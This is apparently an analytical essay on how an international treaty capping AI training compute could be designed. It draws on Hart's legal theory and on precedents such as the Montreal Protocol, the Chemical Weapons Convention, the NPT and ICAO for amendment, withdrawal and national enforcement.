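In slides for a talk also called *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, Lefkowitz points to Hart's statement that international law lacks the rules of change and adjudication "which provide for legislature and courts". Lefkowitz takes this wording to leave room for other kinds of rules of change and adjudication.

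Lefkowitz therefore distinguishes two meanings of "legal system". One is a hierarchy of rules, and he admits that international law has more of this than Hart thought. The other is a hierarchy of people, divided into officials and subjects. International law has little of this, and Lefkowitz's later chapter *H.L.A. Hart* (2020) suggests that few of Hart's critics would deny it.

Adil Ahmad Haque reads Hart differently in *International Law*, a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. He notes that Hart spends only three paragraphs of his final section on the missing institutions and four pages on the missing basic rule. Haque imagines states accepting any treaty ratified by two-thirds of them as binding on all. They would then have general legislation and a rule that ranked above the others, but no standing legislature and no separate class of rulers.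 Hart's remark about treaties that bind outsiders suggests he would have counted this as a system.

Hart's text supports both readings, and he may not have separated the two ideas. The difference matters for AI because, if Haque is right, states could create a legal system for training runs without first building a central institution. They would only have to accept a single rule, for example that a limit ratified by the states with most of the world's advanced chips binds every state.

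However, such a rule would not solve the problem Lefkowitz stresses. If each state still decided for itself whether another had exceeded the limit, nobody could settle who had broken the law, even though everyone knew what it was.

Joseph Raz, a student of Hart's, argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that a legal system needs norm-applying institutions to settle such questions, but does not need a legislature. These institutions, of which courts are the main example, have the power to determine people's rights and duties. They must do so by applying existing rules, and their rulings bind even if they are mistaken.

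The last condition matters most for an AI treaty. Any government can announce that China has broken the treaty, but only an institution of the kind Raz describes could make a finding that China was legally obliged to act on even while believing it to be wrong. By this test, an inspector who reports suspicious electricity use is not yet an official in the full sense, because the report is only evidence until the treaty gives someone the power to turn it into a binding decision.

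Pavel (2018), in *Is International Law a Hartian Legal System?*, doubts that any test this neat will work. She argues that Hart oversimplified his own conditions, and that a more accurate account of them gives "a less precise yardstick". International law may already have had a rule of recognition when Hart was writing. She still concludes that it falls short of a Hartian legal system, but for different reasons than Hart's. According to Bisogni, she thinks it lacks a rule of adjudication. If so, she and Raz point to the same gap, although Hart wrote more about the rule of recognition.

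### Do officials agree on what counts as law?

Green (2021), in *The Precarious Rationality of International Law*, criticizes the claim by Payandeh and others that international law has a rule of recognition. Green takes no side on whether Hart was right to call international law a set of rules rather than a system.

Green argues that it is not enough to say treaty texts make law because officials treat them as making law, since the officials' behaviour also needs a justification. Green imagines the International Court of Justice announcing that the content of customary law now depends on a coin toss. Nobody could refute the judges by citing past practice, because they would reply that past practice no longer counted. Green thinks the real objection is that a coin toss would not serve peace or help states coordinate, which appeals to values rather than to what officials do.

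The argument has some force against lawyers who use Hart's theory to justify legal conclusions. But Green accepts that similar objections arise for national law, so the problem is not specific to treaties. Green also does not object to using Hart's theory to describe legal systems, which was Hart's main purpose.

Green's other argument is stronger when applied to states. A rule of recognition exists only if officials largely agree about what counts as law. Nearly all international lawyers endorse the list in Article 38, but they disagree about how to apply it, including whether UN resolutions are evidence of custom and whether a custom can bind a state without its consent. After the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of the customary laws of war, the United States complained that it gave too much weight to documents such as military manuals as evidence of law.

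Most of Green's examples concern custom, however. Lawyers agree much more about what makes a treaty valid, partly because the Vienna Convention sets out the criteria. Payandeh notes that even countries outside the Convention, such as the United States, regard it as stating the existing rules. A training cap would be written into a treaty as numerical limits. Green's worry would apply again if someone claimed that the cap had become customary law and so bound countries that never signed.

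### Does an AI agency need central officials?

The international order has no officials who act for all states. We can infer from Hart that an international AI agency therefore cannot be modelled on a national regulator only if we also assume that a treaty cannot create such officials for its own members, and that an agency without them could not do a regulator's work.

A regulator's licence has legal effect because judges, police and ministers accept the rules that give the regulator its powers. If no officials accepted such rules, the regulator's "licences" would only be advice, whatever its technical expertise. This part of the argument is conceptual. It follows from what a legal power is, so evidence about how states behave could not change it.

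The claim that no officials act for all states is empirical. Hart treated it that way, and Bisogni's title comes from Hart's remark that the question is "one of fact". The claim was largely true when Hart's book appeared in 1961 and still is, but less so, because four decades later the Security Council passed its general resolutions on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The Council could probably impose a training limit on every UN member in the same way. The main obstacle is the veto, which is political, not inherent in law.

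The European Union shows that a treaty can create officials for its own members. Its treaties set up a legislature that can outvote a member government and a court with compulsory jurisdiction over governments. Under the AI Act, the European Commission directly supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models and can fine them. The Commission has no police and relies on national authorities to collect a fine that a company refuses to pay. But national judges mostly accept that EU law takes priority over national statutes, so the EU largely meets Hart's condition about officials.

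The EU already has a treaty-based regulator with special powers over models above a compute threshold. Austin would have to say that the member states had merged into one composite state, which most of them would deny.

The EU is weak evidence about the United States and China, though. Its members are neighbours with broadly similar governments, and they spent decades getting used to common courts. None of them had to let a military rival's inspectors into laboratories it considered vital to winning that rivalry.

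Hart's account does not show that an agency without central officials must fail. Like Austin's classification, it does not predict whether states would comply with a training cap.

Hart's argument does rule out copying a national regulator's powers into a treaty and assuming they will work as they do at home. If a national agency can order a developer to stop because a court will back the order, the treaty's drafters have to say who will back the treaty body's order. Lefkowitz gives similar advice for reforming international law generally, which is to start from the absence of a legislature, compulsory courts and central enforcement, and to accept that law may sometimes be a weak tool.

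### Could one treaty be a small legal system?

Even if international law as a whole is only a set of rules, a single treaty could be better organised. Lawyers have already applied Hart's model to the World Trade Organization and the European Community, the EU's predecessor. Lefkowitz himself allows that the growth of tribunals and rule-making bodies created by treaty might be a reason to revise Hart's verdict, if these bodies are really independent of the states that set them up.

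MIRI's agreement would cure at least two of the defects Hart identified. Anyone could find the limits in the text and the Executive Council's decisions, so the parties would in effect have a rule of recognition. The Council could also update the technical rules, which is a power of change. Adjudication would be harder because the Council acts by consensus, so it could not find that the United States or China had broken the agreement without that country's consent.

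It is also unclear who the officials and the subjects would be. The agreement would look a lot like a legal system to Brazil, which would have to follow rules that the United States and China could change without Brazil. It would look more like a contract between the United States and China, because each would have a veto.

The earlier draft treaty, whose council could outvote anyone, fits Hart's model better. The superpowers are more likely to sign the later design, which is less like a legal system between them.

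The shared acceptance of secondary rules that Hart requires of officials would also be fragile here. He knew that national legal systems can break down when, for example, courts and governments disagree about who has the last word. Many survive such disagreements because most judges and civil servants carry on as before. But if one member of a council of two stopped accepting its procedures, the other could not keep them going alone.

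Drafters could reduce this risk by giving official roles to more people, such as inspectors employed by the treaty body and national judges who apply the limits as domestic law. Some of these officials might keep accepting the rules after their political leaders lost interest.

Raz would still not call the result a legal system, because he thought a legal system claims authority to regulate any kind of behaviour and to override other institutions in its society. A university or a sports league has rules for making and applying its own rules but claims no such authority, and an AI treaty would be more like them. The treaty's rule of recognition would also not be ultimate in Hart's sense, since the treaty would bind only because of *pacta sunt servanda*, the principle that treaties must be kept, which its council did not make and could not repeal.

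But a body can have authority over its members without being a legal system. In 2023 an independent commission took ten points from Everton, an English football club, for breaking the Premier League's spending rules. The club objected strongly, appealed through the league's procedure and got four points back. It accepted the outcome because it had agreed to the rules and wanted to keep playing in the league. A treaty body could have similar authority over a country that needed imported chips. It would have much less over the United States or China, which could keep training models outside the treaty.

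## How treaty rules are made, updated and left

A national regulator can usually change its technical limits without asking the firms that must follow them. The European Commission, for example, can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The new figure takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. A developer can't opt out while it sells models in the EU.

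A treaty body can have a similar power, but only if the parties agreed to it when they joined. Otherwise each change needs new consent, which can take years.

### Amendment by ratification

By default, states amend a treaty the way they made it, by negotiating a text that each government then ratifies under its own constitution. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that never accepts it, so the old and new versions of the treaty can apply side by side.

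Suppose the United States and China had agreed to a cap of 10^24 FLOP and then negotiated a lower cap of 10^23. If only the United States ratified the lower cap, the old one would still apply between the two countries. American companies would object to working under a tighter cap than their Chinese competitors, so each government would have a reason to wait for the other to ratify first.

The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a fairly successful example of this procedure. It phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Kigali Story*, the parties adopted it on 15 October 2016, the twentieth ratification came on 17 November 2017, and it entered into force 2.2 years after adoption, on 1 January 2019. Part of the delay was deliberate, since the negotiators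 had written that date into the text as the earliest possible.

By then 65 countries had ratified, according to IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming* (2019), but the United States and China had not. A country that ratifies later is bound only from the ninetieth day after its ratification. China ratified in 2021 and the United States in October 2022, so the American duties began more than six years after the amendment was adopted.

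Scher and colleagues note that neither the NPT nor the 1967 Outer Space Treaty has ever been amended. An amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all parties, including every recognised nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board.

### Silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, struggled to update its 1960 convention on safety at sea because two-thirds of the parties had to accept any amendment. The parties adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none entered into force because too few parties accepted them.

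The 1974 convention reversed the default. Changes to most of the technical rules now take effect unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Lawyers call this tacit acceptance. States have at least a year to object, and the change enters into force six months after that period ends. A state that objects is not bound by the new rule, even if the rule enters into force for other states.

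The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) uses a similar method for the technical annexes to its convention. Its Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard becomes effective unless a majority of member states disapprove within a set period of at least three months. A state that finds a standard impracticable can depart from it but must notify ICAO of the difference.

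Tacit acceptance prevents slow or distracted governments from holding up a rule change, but it is less effective when governments disagree with the change. The governments most likely to object to a lower training cap are those whose companies train the largest models, and their consent matters most. In shipping, a state gains little by objecting, because foreign ports can detain a ship that falls short of the current rules, wherever it is registered. A training run never has to pass through another country, so other governments can't stop it in the same way.

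The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a closer precedent, since the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI treaty could borrow the convention's simpler procedure for technical changes. If the convention's Executive Council recommends a change to the lists of controlled chemicals, the change is approved unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote.

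The parties first added chemicals to the lists after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, with the nerve agent Novichok. Western states and Russia each proposed additions, and the conference adopted both sets by consensus in November 2019. They took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. This precedent is encouraging, but no government was openly trying to make these chemicals, whereas several openly want larger AI models.

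### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol goes beyond tacit acceptance. Article 2(9) lets the parties make "adjustments" that bind every party, including any that voted against them.

An adjustment can tighten or reschedule the cuts in gases that the Protocol already controls. It can also revise the gases' ozone-depleting potentials, which weight each gas by the damage it does to the ozone layer. Under the later wording of the article, published on the website of Japan's industry ministry, METI, the secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting where the parties vote on it. The parties must try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the change.

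The 1987 text, which UNEP reproduces, also required this majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled gases, so the biggest consumers could together block a change. An amendment adopted in 1990 replaced that test with two majorities, one among developing countries and one among the rest. Countries negotiating an AI treaty would face the same choice, and a test weighted by computing power would give the United States and China much more control than one that counted states.

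Adjustments cannot add a new gas to the list. That takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. HFCs do not deplete ozone and were not on the list, so the parties had to use the slower amendment procedure for them. In September 1997 the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at one meeting. The adjustments were to enter into force six months after the United Nations notified governments of them, but the amendment did not enter into force until November 1999.

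In an AI treaty of this kind, lowering a training cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would be an adjustment. Limiting something the treaty did not already cover, such as the computation that trained models use to answer questions, would need an amendment. Drafters would therefore want to list many kinds of computation from the start, even those they did not strictly limit.

The six months also run from the official notice, not from the vote. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, which entered into force eight months later, on 5 August 1996. With the six months of advance circulation, a change at that pace takes about 14 months from proposal to entry into force.

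This precedent has a more serious limit. The parties have so far adopted their adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows whether a large country would carry out one it had voted against. The prospect of losing a vote may have made some governments more willing to compromise, but it is hard to tell.

### What delay does to a cap of 10^24 FLOP

If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a fixed cap on training computation becomes *r^t* times looser in effect after *t* years. Suppose states agree that their cap of 10^24 FLOP is too high and adopt a lower one. If the lower cap takes 2.2 years to enter into force, as the Kigali Amendment did, developers may still train at 10^24 FLOP until then.

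If algorithms improve threefold a year, the cap becomes 3^2.2, or about 11, times looser. A training run at the limit could then achieve what would have taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. If they improve sixfold a year, the cap becomes about 52 times looser, and a run at the limit could achieve what would have taken 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train GPT-4. With a six-month adjustment, the cap would be only 1.7 or 2.4 times looser, respectively.

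How many times looser the cap becomes, by the length of the delay:

| Yearly improvement | 6 months | 14 months | 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 3.6 | 11 |
| 6-fold | 2.4 | 8.1 | 52 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 15 | 160 |

The negotiators would also have to allow for future improvement when they set the new cap. To be as strict after 2.2 years as the old cap was at the start, the new one would have to be about 9 × 10^22 FLOP if improvement is threefold a year, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP if it is sixfold.

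Nobody knows the true rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, but from the falling cost of running models rather than training them.

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which places 179 models on a single scale of ability. The paper uses Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with computation alone, and attributes the remaining gains to better algorithms and data. The estimate depends heavily on the Llama generation used, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post, Anson Ho gives a personal best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from two to fifty.

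MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. It measures how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. This is close to what a treaty's drafters need to know, since the cap is meant to keep small training runs from reaching dangerous levels of ability. At sixtyfold a year, even a six-month delay in lowering the cap would make it almost eight times looser.

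However, all these estimates come from years when developers were free to train ever larger models. Ho discusses research suggesting that some of the best-known improvements help more in larger runs, so progress would be slower under a cap. The research implies progress of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, though the researchers extrapolated this from experiments of at most 10^18. Some gains also come from training small models on the output of larger ones, and a ban would cut off the supply of new large models. MIRI's agreement would restrict research on algorithms as well. Yet even at 2.2-fold a year, a delay as long as Kigali's would make the cap almost six times looser.

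Another advantage of a fast procedure is that the parties don't have to settle this dispute first. If improvement is between twofold and tenfold a year, a six-month delay loosens the cap by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2. A 2.2-year delay loosens it by a factor of 4.6 to 160, so governments that disagreed about the rate would disagree enormously about the right cap.

Drafters could also write the reductions into the treaty in advance, as the Kigali Amendment does with its schedule for cutting HFCs by more than 80% over 30 years. If the cap fell threefold each year while algorithms improved sixfold, it would in effect be 4.6 times looser after 2.2 years, compared with 52 times for a fixed cap. The cap could not keep falling at this rate for long, because after four years it would be about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which the largest unmonitored cluster under MIRI's agreement could reach in little more than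 a week. The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall too, and inspectors would then have many more buildings to visit.

### Who could change the cap under MIRI's texts

Both of MIRI's texts let the Director-General, who runs the technical staff, change the training threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

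Under the draft treaty, the Council seeks consensus for up to 24 hours, then decides by a majority of those present and voting. Ten of its fifteen members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the limit for the whole world. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* requires a two-thirds majority to exempt particular projects. Raising the limit for everyone could therefore take fewer votes than letting one medical project exceed it, which the drafters are unlikely to have intended.

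Amendments to the main text are much harder to pass. A third of the parties must support considering one, and then every party must accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, a party that doesn't respond within 90 days is counted as accepting it, but a single rejection still defeats it. The drafters want to protect the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it, but a majority of the Council could raise the cap, which is the most important number in the treaty. A better rule might let a simple majority lower the cap and require a much larger majority to raise it.

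In MIRI's agreement, the United States and China must both approve any lasting change. If either benefits from a cap that has become too loose, it can withhold approval of an emergency cut, which then expires after 30 days and restores the old limit. The agreement could instead keep a cut in force unless both governments rejected it, but neither is likely to give an international official that much power.

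The two governments can also amend the main text by themselves, while other parties may only submit recommendations. Brazil would have a vote under the Montreal Protocol's procedure, but under MIRI's agreement its only way to avoid an amendment it could not accept would be to leave.

### Leaving a treaty

A state can usually leave a treaty. A developer can move abroad, but it cannot opt out of a country's law while it operates there.

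Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a party withdraw from a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw, and the departing party must give at least twelve months' notice. An AI treaty without an exit clause would therefore be difficult to leave lawfully.

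Article 62 allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use this rule to escape a treaty on building dams on the Danube, even though communism had collapsed since the treaty was signed.

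Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a state might invoke Article 62 if a country outside an AI treaty came close to overtaking the members. This seems doubtful, because Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee. The negotiators would have foreseen such a country, and MIRI's texts include clauses for dealing with one. Faster algorithms would be equally poor grounds, since everyone expects them.

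Most arms control treaties avoid these questions by including an exit clause. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and state what the events were.

In the United States, leaving a treaty is also easier than joining one. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a formal treaty, but in practice presidents have withdrawn on their own authority. George W. Bush did so in 2001 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles.

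### North Korea and the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not accept IAEA inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and the agency asked to examine two more sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme.

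That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. On 9 October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

Lawyers still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid. North Korea claimed that its 1993 notice had only been suspended, with one day left to run. Others replied that Article X requires a full three months' notice each time. The dispute matters less than it first appears, because even on the second reading the notice would have run out in April 2003, more than three years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

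The more important objection is that a state should not be able to break a treaty and then escape it by leaving. But Article X does not require a state to be complying with the treaty when it withdraws. Under the general law of treaties, North Korea would remain responsible for breaches it committed as a member, but this does not show that it was still a member in 2006.

The parties have never settled whether North Korea has left the NPT. At their 2003 meeting, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to display it. Finke counts 190 parties to the treaty and Scher and colleagues count 191, probably because North Korea's status is unsettled. After North Korea's nuclear test, the Security Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718 and demanded that it retract its withdrawal. The Council could do this because North Korea was still a member of the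 UN.

North Korea built up its nuclear programme while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and left when inspection became inconvenient. That order of events is troubling for AI, because a party to an AI treaty could lawfully gather a large number of chips in monitored data centres and then give notice of withdrawal.

MIRI's texts are meant to prevent this. They use the NPT's wording about extraordinary events but require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Other states could still take action against it after it left.

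A government leaving the treaty to train a larger model would probably not surrender its chips first. The drafters also mention technical barriers, such as chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences, or switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres. These would be harder to escape than a treaty clause, but they would have to be in place before any government wanted to leave.

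### How much notice?

Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental agreements. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The terms mostly covered states that wanted to leave early. Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three months in the treaty text.

| Agreement | Notice | Must the state give reasons? | Who had used the clause by mid-2026 |
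|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, to end no earlier than 1936 | No | Japan |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | Yes | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Yes | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Yes | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Yes | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, after the first 3 years | No | United States, twice |

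These are prominent agreements, not a representative sample. Governments that respect the law also leave treaties. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, because they feared Russia.

Finke recommends that an AI treaty require four months' notice of withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke argues that the notice period should be no longer than that. Four months would be fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau.

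The calculation assumes a limit so high that a run needs roughly a whole American frontier data centre, so it doesn't apply to MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100 chips at full speed would reach that cap in under two weeks, and an outsider could put that many in an existing building. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period would then have to be a matter of weeks.

MIRI's twelve months are meant to give the other members time to make sure that a departing state cannot race, whereas Finke wants members to be able to race if an outsider does. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, Finke's clause would release members at the worst moment. But a government that thought the danger smaller, or its rivals more threatening, might refuse to join without a quick way to leave.

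Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no one outside the treaty could realistically build frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That seems weak evidence, since Japan gave notice in 1934, almost as soon as the treaty allowed. Finke would also have the agreement end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing the cap or extended the agreement for two more years. A fixed end date gives governments less reason to leave early, but it also lets developers prepare for that date.

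### A rule of change with an exit

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure lets the meeting of the parties set a new limit that binds even those that voted against it. The procedure is what Hart called a rule of change, and it fixes the problem of static rules, which can't be deliberately updated.

This power, unlike a parliament's, comes from the consent of the states it binds, and any party may later withdraw that consent. After its first four years, a party can leave the Protocol on a year's notice, but it then faces the Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties.

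Treaty rules can be binding even if members have the right to leave. Britain was always free to leave the European Union, but its courts applied EU law until it did. The right to leave does limit how much a majority can demand. If a council outvoted China and lowered the cap to 10^23 FLOP, China's obligations would change, and it would then have to choose between accepting the lower cap and giving a year's notice of withdrawal.

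## National regulators as the treaty's officials

If China accepted a cap of 10^23 FLOP, the treaty body would normally have no power to apply it to a laboratory in Hangzhou. The usual solution is for each government to write the treaty's rule into its own law, have its own regulator license and check companies, and prosecute offenders in its own courts.

In the 1930s, the French jurist Georges Scelle called this *dédoublement fonctionnel*, or role splitting. He argued that the international order has so few officials of its own that national officials do its work as well as their own state's. A British customs officer who stops an illegal shipment of a nerve gas ingredient enforces British law, but in Scelle's terms she also acts for every state that has agreed to ban nerve gas. Kelsen said much the same of the avenger in a village without courts, though the customs officer answers to superiors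 and judges.

Role splitting partly answers the objection that international law has no officials. But the national officials who fill this role accept the treaty's rule only indirectly, through national law. The customs officer applies it because an Act of Parliament requires her to. If Parliament repealed the Act, she would have to let the next shipment through, even though the treaty would still bind Britain.

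### Chemical weapons

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to adopt the laws needed to carry out the treaty, especially criminal laws. The party must then tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) what it has done, as VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains. The criminal law must cover everyone on the party's territory and its own nationals abroad, so a British chemist can't avoid it by working in another country. Each party also names a national authority to deal with the OPCW.

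Britain's authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. According to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the authority handles declarations, inspections and licences under a 1996 Act that puts duties on companies, universities and individuals. An ink manufacturer that uses more than a tonne a year of thiodiglycol, which is also an ingredient of mustard gas, has to declare it to the authority, which reports to the OPCW. The one-tonne threshold works much like a compute threshold for AI. If the manufacturer lies, it breaks British law and a British court can punish it.

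National courts also decide how broadly the treaty's terms apply within their country. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the door handles and letterbox of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American law that implements the convention, whose wording covers almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law did not apply to her crime.

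The result was sensible, and the OPCW had no part in it. Under an AI treaty, American judges could likewise decide that post-training did not count towards the cap while Chinese judges decided that it did, and neither court would have to follow the other.

Many states are also slow to pass the laws, although the convention has been in force since 1997. OPCW (2025) reports that 166 of the 193 parties had adopted implementing legislation, and the other 27 had none or had not submitted information. Only 130 parties had laws covering all the measures the OPCW treats as basic. The corresponding figures in OPCW (2021) were 158 with legislation and 119 with all the basic laws. At that pace, the 63 parties without a full set of basic laws would need about 25 more years. These figures also depend on governments' own reports.

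A treaty on training runs could work despite gaps in countries with few AI chips, but only while the chips stayed elsewhere. A developer can rent computing power in another country far more easily than a chemical company can move a plant.

Delay in a leading country would matter more. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and American companies made their first declarations in 2000. A similar three-year delay in carrying out an AI treaty would leave training runs unregulated in one of the two countries the treaty most needed to cover.

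### Aviation safety

In aviation, an international body, ICAO, also checks the national regulators. Each state licenses its own pilots, aircraft and airlines under ICAO's standards. ICAO's auditors then examine the state's aviation law and whether its officials can oversee airlines and airports. They can report a "significant safety concern", but ICAO cannot ground an aircraft.

Other states do have that power over their own airspace. Under Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, a state must recognise another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the rules they were issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that Chinese aviation law repeats this condition.

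The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also makes its own assessment of whether a foreign country's regulator meets ICAO standards, and can restrict that country's airlines if the regulator does not. Because the FAA assesses the regulator and not the airline, these restrictions can fall on a well-run airline.

In May 2021, for example, the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones. Mexico amended its civil aviation law in 2023 and regained the higher rating that September. The United States did not need a vote at ICAO to lower or restore the rating, and Mexico's legislators had a good commercial reason to change the law.

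Some governments fail audits because they lack expertise. Trager and colleagues describe how, after a 2016 ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. Under an AI treaty, governments would need similar help, since few employ people who can inspect a training run.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose applying this method to AI through an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. Its assessors would check whether a country had enacted the agreed standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force already grades countries' defences against money laundering in a similar way, by checking their laws and scoring 11 practical outcomes.

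In one version of the standards, each country would have to license data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips, models trained with more than a set amount of computation (for example, 10^24 FLOP), and the firms that train those models. Data centres could not supply computing power to unlicensed firms and would have to report customers training frontier models.

A thousand H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks, so a data centre just under its own threshold could host a run at the model threshold without having to report it. Trager and colleagues offer both thresholds only as examples, but the one for data centres would have to be much lower.

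Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. In the stricter version of the plan, a country would have to write these refusals into its law to be certified.

Suppose Brazil's regulator ignored an unlicensed training run and Brazil lost its certificate. Normally, each of Brazil's trading partners would hope that the others bore the cost of punishing it. Under this arrangement, Japanese law would already require Japan to refuse the goods. A Japanese government that wanted to spare Brazil would have to change that law and risk Japan's own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would take more political will to launch, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

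The import rule would be hard to apply. Airport officials can see where an aircraft is registered, but customs officers can't tell whether a Brazilian shoe company used an uncertified model to design its shoes. A strict reading could also cover most of a country's exports, because so many companies now use AI. A rule limited to AI models and chips would be much easier to enforce.

The organisation would also be unlikely to refuse the United States a certificate, since the other members would then have to give up American AI products. The FAA can downgrade Mexico with little harm to the United States, but Mexico could not do the same in return.

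Trager and colleagues leave inspection of companies to national regulators partly to protect secrets. American developers would not want an international staff, which might include Chinese nationals, to learn how they train their models. Small states could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them, but the penalties would still come from their own law. Keeping secrets within a country means that other countries have to trust its regulator, whose work they can see only from outside.

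### Regulators or safety institutes?

Belfield gives national regulators much the same job, but would enforce it when a country buys chips rather than when it sells goods. The regulators' powers would grow in stages. Developers could at first have to notify the government of a planned training run, and later have to get its approval. They could also have to share safety tests at first, with regulators later gaining the power to block a model's release. Regulators could also make developers protect their models better. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by the American research organisation RAND. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal gangs from stealing a model.

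Scholefield and colleagues rely on AI safety institutes instead. This is a weaker legal basis, because the institutes are mostly scientific bodies that test models with the developers' cooperation. They could order a pause only if national law gave them that power.

If a country passed such a law, its institute would become something close to Belfield's regulator. The institutes have staff who can test advanced models, and a new regulator probably would not. A government could sensibly let the institute do the testing and give a regulator the power to order a pause.

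### The Council of Europe's convention

States have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, although it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. Parties must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The convention relies on role splitting. Under Article 26, each party must set up or choose independent, expert bodies with adequate powers to oversee compliance. Each party then reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis of the treaty's slow progress, describes the conference as neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. The conference could still interpret the text and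 build shared expectations about what parties should do.

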